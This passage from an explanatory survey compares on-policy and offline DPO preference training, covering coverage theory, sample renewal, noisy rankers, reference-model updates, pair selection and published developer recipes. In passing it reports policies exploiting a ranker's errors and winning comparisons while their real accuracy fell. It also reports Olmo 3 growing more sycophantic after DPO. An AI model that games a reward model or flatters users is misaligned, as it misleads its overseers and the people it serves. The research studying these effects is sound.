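where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, φ a fixed list of numerical features of the response, and θ the weights that training adjusts. The optimal policy π\* must also have this form, with weights $\theta^*$ at most a distance $R$ from zero. The proof also needs π\*'s responses to vary along every feature, and it needs a mild condition on how coverage worsens with distance.

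Coverage here concerns features instead of individual responses. A policy covers π\* with coefficient $C$ if, along any combination of features, the variance of π\*'s responses is at most $C$ times that of the policy's own. For example, if half of π\*'s responses include a worked example, that feature has a variance of 0.25. If only 1% of the SFT model's responses include one, the variance is about 0.01, so $C$ is at least 25. $C(r)$ is the worst coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It is at most $e^{2r}$, so it approaches 1 as the policy approaches the target.

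If a policy at distance $r_k$ supplies $n$ labelled pairs, DPO on those pairs gives a new policy at a distance $r_{k+1}$ that satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that stay the same from round to round. The shorter distance improves coverage, which shortens the distance further in the next round. The table illustrates this with $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 2, and batches just large enough for the first to halve the distance.

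| Batches used | Distance, sampling from the latest policy | Distance, always sampling from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The learner in the last column trains on all its batches together, while the other uses only the newest batch and still gets closer.

To come within a distance ε of the target, a learner that samples only from the starting model needs, in the worst case, at least

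$$n_{\text{offline}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

pairs, where Ω means "at least a constant times". This lower bound holds for every method of learning from such pairs, not only DPO. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of about

$$n_{\text{round}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\right)$$

If $R = 10$, $C(R) = 20{,}000$ and ε = 0.1, then, ignoring constants, the offline learner needs two million pairs, while the on-policy learner needs 100,000, collected in five rounds of 20,000.

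Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because the factor multiplying the coverage coefficient is only $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for the on-policy learner, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the other. The on-policy learner still needs $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs when ε is small, so the total doesn't shrink exponentially. Both learners need roughly $C(R)$ pairs before they make reliable progress, so more rounds don't help a model that almost never writes a good response.

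The theory also assumes that the labels express the true preferences. If a ranker supplies the labels, the policy converges to the ranker's preferences instead. The proof therefore explains how fast a policy can learn the preferences expressed in its labels, but it doesn't show whether they match the true ones.

Under a stronger assumption about coverage, the best schedule uses large batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to vary along every feature. Finding that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is unrealistic for long text. The result is still a theoretical reason to mix a model's own samples with well-chosen outside ones.

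### How many renewals are enough?

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared five rounds of fresh samples with five passes over the first round's samples, and averaged the results over five runs. The policy improved substantially with fresh samples, but with reused samples it soon stopped improving and got worse after the first pass.

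They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to rank the responses. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Off-policy DPO raised the win rate to 41.3% after three passes, about 70% of the gain from three rounds. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two final models scored about the same.

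The semi-online experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues varied the interval between renewals. Arena-Hard in the table is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| New samples | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
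| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

An interval that works on one task may not work on another. In mathematics, renewing the samples every 100 steps worked as well as renewing them at every step, but on user requests it made training too unstable to use. The difference may again come from repetition, since 100 steps meant about three passes over the same responses to user requests but less than one pass in mathematics. On Arena-Hard, renewing every ten steps was also clearly worse than online training, although it was nearly as good on AlpacaEval 2.

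In the mathematics experiments, the runs with renewed samples also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed, so some of the five-point gain may come from updating the reference model. That cannot explain the larger gain on user requests, where every DPO run kept the reference model fixed.

A model can also lose abilities that the ranker doesn't score, even when the samples are fresh. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO only on user requests, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both user requests and mathematics raised it to 57.3%.

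### When the ranker is poor

*Towards Bridging the Gap* tests how worse labels affect repeated rounds. A large reward model supplied the true preferences for Anthropic's dialogues, and the researchers flipped a share of the labels before training the ranker and the policies. The table gives win rates averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Labels flipped | DPO on fixed pairs | Three rounds of iterative DPO | Fixed pairs with the ranker's probabilities |
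|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 11.3% | 39.9% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, the iterative policy got worse every round, falling from 19.3% after the first to 11.3% after the third. DPO on the fixed pairs did little damage, probably because random errors pull the policy in different directions and partly cancel. A bad ranker makes the same mistakes on every batch, so the errors add up.

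The last column of the table shows a way to use a ranker without sampling. The ranker estimates the probability $q$ that people would prefer the chosen response, and the policy learns to match a blend of that estimate and the original label. If $p$ is the preference probability that the policy implies, the loss for one pair is

$$-\,q' \log p \;-\; (1-q')\log(1-p), \qquad q' = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q$$

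where α sets the weight of the original label. With α at 1 this is ordinary DPO, which always rewards a wider gap between the two responses. With α at 0 and $q$ at 60%, the loss is lowest when $p$ is also 60%, so a doubtful pair stops pushing the policy early.

This took 1.55 hours, 42% less than the iterative version. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* calls the two methods comparable, but the iterative one scored almost five points higher with clean labels. The results suggest that a ranker makes better use of existing pairs and that new samples improve the policy further if the ranker is accurate.

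### Renewing the reference model too

Each round of iterative DPO usually takes the previous round's policy as its reference model, which weakens the KL penalty. Kim and colleagues show the effect by assuming that every round finds its optimal policy exactly. After $K$ rounds with the same reward and the same β, the result is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{K\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

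which is the same as one round with β divided by $K$. In the earlier example with two responses, the good one should have a probability of 40% at β = 1. Four rounds with an updated reference model raise it to 93%, the right answer for β = 0.25. With enough rounds, the policy would give only the response that the ranker scores highest.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, the distortion carries over into the next round's reference model, and later rounds can amplify it.

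The experimental results are more mixed. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and updates its reference model every round. The model's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted part of the reward already learned was still improving at the fifth round, but had reached only 44.1%. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO was less accurate and more likely to collapse into very short answers when the reference model was fixed than when it was updated.

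Both findings can be true. Updating the reference model loosens the KL penalty's restriction on the policy, which helps while the ranker's judgments still improve the policy and hurts once the policy has begun to exploit the ranker's errors. Developers who update the reference model should therefore treat the number of rounds as another setting that controls the KL penalty.

### Which samples to compare

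Eight responses to a prompt can form 28 pairs, but most recipes use only one or a few. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and found no substantial difference from using a single random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer.

More elaborate selection didn't do much better than random selection in online training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a method that chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The experiments used models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and several rankers, from a small classifier to GPT-5. The selection method did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long.

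Selecting pairs did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one ranker and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The large average losses came from a few random-pair runs that collapsed, while others were much less affected. Developers could catch such runs with less effort by checking benchmark accuracy during training. Checking the win rate would not be enough, because with the weakest ranker some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points.

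Selection is more attractive when people supply the labels. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study a developer who can generate many responses from the SFT model but can pay for only a limited number of human comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain and the two responses differ in ways that matter to the policy. All else being equal, a comparison with even odds provides about five times as much information as one where one response has a 95% chance of winning. But comparing two nearly identical responses provides almost no information, even though the odds are also even.

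Han and colleagues combine both considerations in a matrix that measures how precisely a set of comparisons would determine the policy's parameters, giving more weight to the parameters that affect the policy's final quality. They prove upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall that depend on this matrix, and they use the matrix to choose pairs. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, their method needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

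This does not contradict the result for online DPO. People would need about 1,000 hours to label one pair for each of 60,000 prompts at a minute per pair, so a method that halves the number of labels would save about 500 hours. A ranker can label the same pairs so quickly that selecting which ones to label may take more time than it saves.

### One batch for a research agent

Renewing samples is particularly demanding for agents, because each response may require many web searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer difficult questions by searching the web, without online training. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 records of other models' successful searches. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each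 of the two worst, giving up to four pairs per task, and used the resulting set of about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

The alternative was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of online reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 GRPO steps took about 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per step, and cost about $350 in search fees.

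| Benchmark | OffSeeker after fine-tuning | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B, trained with online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Training on one batch of its own attempts improved every one of OffSeeker's scores, by 2.2 points on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning, and OffSeeker's even split with WebExplorer supports that. But the split doesn't rule out a benefit from online training, because the two models also differ in their fine-tuning data and the comparison includes no online version of OffSeeker. Results for other agents in the same comparison were mixed. Reinforcement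 learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp, but left the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive at about 15.

The saving is also smaller than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues list zero search fees for training, which evidently excludes the searches that produced the fine-tuning records and the pairs. Those searches happen only once, however, and other developers can reuse the published data for free.

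### What developers have adopted

Published recipes show no general move towards fresher samples. The developers of the Olmo models, who release their training data, used judged pairs by many writers for OLMo 2, which Curci and colleagues took as a baseline, and another mix of outside data for Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the Olmo 3 mix. About half of it, 125,000 pairs, followed the delta learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered conversations of several turns.

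The same work found that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically, and that later reinforcement learning did not remove the tendency. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the delta learning pairs. Like the style shortcuts in safety training, this result suggests that always using the same writer for the chosen responses can teach a model that writer's other habits.

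Other developers have reused these pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The developers trained it on Olmo 3's pairs of reasoning texts by the two Qwen models, and at first its benchmark accuracy fell below that of the SFT model, though the same recipe had caused no such fall in an ordinary model. They had set up mechanisms to spread work evenly among the subnetworks at the higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning. The fall therefore came from these mechanisms rather than from the mismatch between the pairs and the model.

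Li and colleagues trained Bilibili's small chat model on its own samples for writing tasks, scoring them with an in-house reward model. They built over 100,000 pairs in all, including pairs for safety, and trained on them for one epoch. In their experience, preference training helped most on tasks where it is easier to tell good answers from bad than to list what a good answer must contain. They report success in getting the model to keep to a requested length, but the only comparison of response sources they describe is between human-written and self-written refusals.

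Mistral used online DPO to train its Ministral 3 models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the current policy generates two responses to each prompt and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses these probabilities instead of treating one response as the definite winner, much like the method that reuses fixed pairs with a ranker's estimates. The developers also let the model run tools during generation, which improved its tool use.

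They report that online training matched human preferences significantly better than both supervised fine-tuning and offline preference training. Online sampling was especially useful against responses that never end, and they automatically marked any response stuck in a loop as the loser. Fixed pairs from other models would rarely contain this fault, so training on them couldn't teach the model to avoid it.

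### Preference pairs alongside reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of the training on problems with checkable answers, but they still train on preference pairs before or after it. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The reasoning versions of Ministral 3 reverse the last two stages. They are trained with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, then with GRPO on more general requests, and finally with online DPO to improve their conversation. The reward model in that last stage is given only the final answers, without the reasoning.

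*Thomson* (2026) uses off-policy pairs to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The developers want the model to identify itself correctly and follow output formats before it starts exploring, and they consider these pairs a more efficient way to teach this than online search. They drop the separate supervised stage and add a supervised term to the DPO training where a task needs one. A second round of DPO uses synthetic pairs for research tasks. Direct calibration makes sense here because a model that hasn't yet learned a required format will rarely produce it in its own samples.

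When both methods use fresh samples, the choice of method may matter less than the fact that the samples are fresh. Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO from the same starting model. GRPO scored 58.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as online DPO. It scored 75.2% on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, about eight points below online DPO, and 54.3 on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, about four points above it. Offline DPO scored well below both on all three benchmarks.
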